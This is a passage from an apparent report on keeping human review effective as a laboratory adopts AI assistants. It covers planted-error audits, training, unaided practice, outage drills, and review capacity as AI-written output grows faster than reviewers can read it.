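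The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues seem to conflict on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. However, if the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people accept more of its outputs, correct or not, will raise their scores even if it doesn't help them find any errors. A laboratory therefore has to measure acceptance of wrong outputs separately.

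Confidence displays are useful only if the tool's confidence tracks its accuracy. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested highlighting that marked words to which the model had given a low probability. A model can give a high probability to every word of a false sentence, and a low probability to a word in a true one because another word would fit equally well. Users rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than advice without highlighting, and did not become better at telling good advice from bad.

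### Planted errors

At airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The software alerts screeners when they miss one, and supervisors learn how often screeners detect threats during ordinary work. A laboratory could do the same by adding known errors to copies of AI-written documents before review.

Planted errors are a well-tested way to measure over-reliance, since most of the experiments above depend on them. None of those experiments tested whether planting a few errors each month keeps reviewers alert. It plausibly would, because people have more reason to search when they expect to find something. If a tool makes one error in 100 outputs and the laboratory plants four more, reviewers will encounter five errors instead of one.

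Software testers use planted errors to estimate how many real ones are left. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory plants ten errors in a long safety document, and reviewers find seven of them along with 14 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers caught about 70% of both, so the document had about 20 real errors and about six remain.

This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. The laboratory should therefore plant errors that look reasonable, like the wrong leak limit in the Idaho safety document, and include some omissions. It can copy mistakes the tool has already made.

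Planting errors to test reviewers mainly takes up the time of specialists who can invent believable ones. Someone must also keep a list of the errors and make sure that none reaches the final document. For nuclear work it is safer to plant them in a separate copy, although staff may then guess that they are being tested. Managers should use the results mainly to improve the process, because reviewers who lose bonuses over missed errors have a reason to warn each other about the planted ones.

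### Training and accountability

Training is cheap to organise, but the evidence that it works is weak. Green cites research showing that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check a system's output. The doctors in the ChatGPT-4o trial described earlier had studied AI but still did much worse when some of the advice was wrong. Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from language models after AI-literacy training, but that finding concerns overall performance, and the trained doctors may not catch more errors.

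Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than courses did. A useful course might therefore have staff practise on the tool's real mistakes in their own field and tell them immediately what they missed. A general lecture on automation bias would probably help staff less.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface, so holding reviewers accountable may help. But requiring a reviewer to sign for every page does not give her time to read it. Green's point about blame suggests that the manager who sets the deadline should also sign, and that the sign-off should state how many hours the review took.

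### Practice without the tool and rehearsed outages

Regular unaided work is the obvious protection against deskilling, and pilots fly manually for this reason, but none of the trials above measured whether it preserves skill. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first might help preserve diagnostic skills, even though it did not help their participants catch errors. A laboratory could therefore have a reason to keep having staff answer first on some tasks, despite the disappointing trials.

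If specialists worked alone before consulting the tool on every task, they would lose most or all of the time it saves. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes unaided and 20 with the tool. A specialist needs 70 minutes if she works alone first and then spends ten minutes comparing her answer with the tool's. If she does this for one task in ten, her average rises from 20 minutes to 25. The laboratory can also check the tool against an independent answer on a tenth of its tasks. It should choose those tasks at random, because people who choose their own will tend to pick easy ones.

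An outage drill tests the institution instead of the individual. Hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their electronic records fail, and a laboratory can rehearse for the loss of an AI assistant. It needs two kinds of drill. In the first, it switches off one supplier's model and moves the work to another supplier's, which shows whether the second contract works in practice. The Pentagon had to find this out during a war. In the second drill, the laboratory switches off every assistant to see whether staff can still do essential work.

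Both drills should record errors as well as delays, since a team can meet its deadline by checking less. A short drill may also understate the disruption a real outage would cause, because staff can postpone difficult work for two days but not for two months. To reduce this problem, the laboratory could name in advance a few tasks that staff must finish during the drill. It should start with work where a delay would do no harm, and expect to lose some output.

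### Review capacity

Even skilled reviewers can find errors only in the work they read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double engineers' output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer produced 2.09 times as many changes per month as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of all changes.

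The company's total number of changes grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 changes made before the target, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 before, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. Each reviewer apparently did about as much careful reading as before, and the extra code was approved without comment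 or received no human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to propose a repair to the same project than a new feature. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few faults, or automated review replaced them well. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed. Such faults can stay hidden much longer in a simulation than in a commercial product, so a steady error count is less reassuring for a laboratory.

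The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and much new code. Evidence from public software projects is less detailed but shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI closed without explicit review.

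He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output. They advise organisations to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and track the code that nobody reads.

Suppose an AI tool produces 40 outputs a day, two of which contain one error each, and each output takes 15 minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take ten hours, but the reviewer has four, so she reads 16. If she picks these at random, they contain 0.8 errors on average. She catches 70% of the errors in what she reads, or an average of 0.56 a day, so 1.44 errors a day get through.

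Suppose the laboratory now ranks the outputs by risk, and the ranking puts 80% of the errors among the 16 she reads. On average, she sees 1.6 errors and catches 1.12, so 0.88 get through. Doubling the staff and selecting outputs at random would give the same result, because two reviewers with four hours each would read 32 of the 40 outputs.

She could also skim all 40 outputs at six minutes each. That would catch more errors than random selection if she still caught over 28% of them, and more than the ranking only if she caught over 56%. The laboratory could plant errors to measure what share she catches at that speed. For work where even 0.88 errors a day is too many, the laboratory has to hold back the unread outputs or have the tool produce fewer.

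The 80% figure is optimistic if nobody has tested it. If a second AI model ranks the outputs by risk, it may give a low risk rating to the same errors that the first model made. The reviewer could read 12 high-risk outputs and four chosen at random from the rest, which would gradually show whether the ranking misses errors. The ranking should also account for harm, so that an unlikely error in a shutdown system ranks above a likely one in a newsletter.

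### When to introduce each measure

A laboratory must put some measures in place before launch because it cannot create them afterwards. It needs to test how well its specialists work without the tool, since nobody can recover that baseline once the specialists have used it for a year. It should count the hours available for review, limit the tool's output to match, and list the outputs that someone must read before release. It also has to start work on a second supplier early, because certifying a replacement system may take more than a year.

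Over-reliance can appear within a single session, so the laboratory should start planting errors in the first weeks. It should also use those weeks to measure how long a proper review takes and adjust the limit on output. Newcomers should do some tasks unaided from the start, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. If the laboratory uses forcing functions, it could introduce them in a random half of its teams and compare how many wrong and right outputs each half accepts.

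The laboratory should repeat the unaided test after about three months. The Polish doctors' detection rate had fallen after they had used their software for that long, although the software may not have been the cause. Full outage drills become informative at about the same time, once people have built routines around the tool. The laboratory should reassess review hours every few months, because the company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output, and the load on reviewers grew during that time.

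When a new model arrives, the laboratory should return to the oversight measures meant for the first weeks of use, since staff will not yet know the model's faults. It should keep the tests that staff take without AI on their original schedule, because people can lose a skill while using several assistants in turn.
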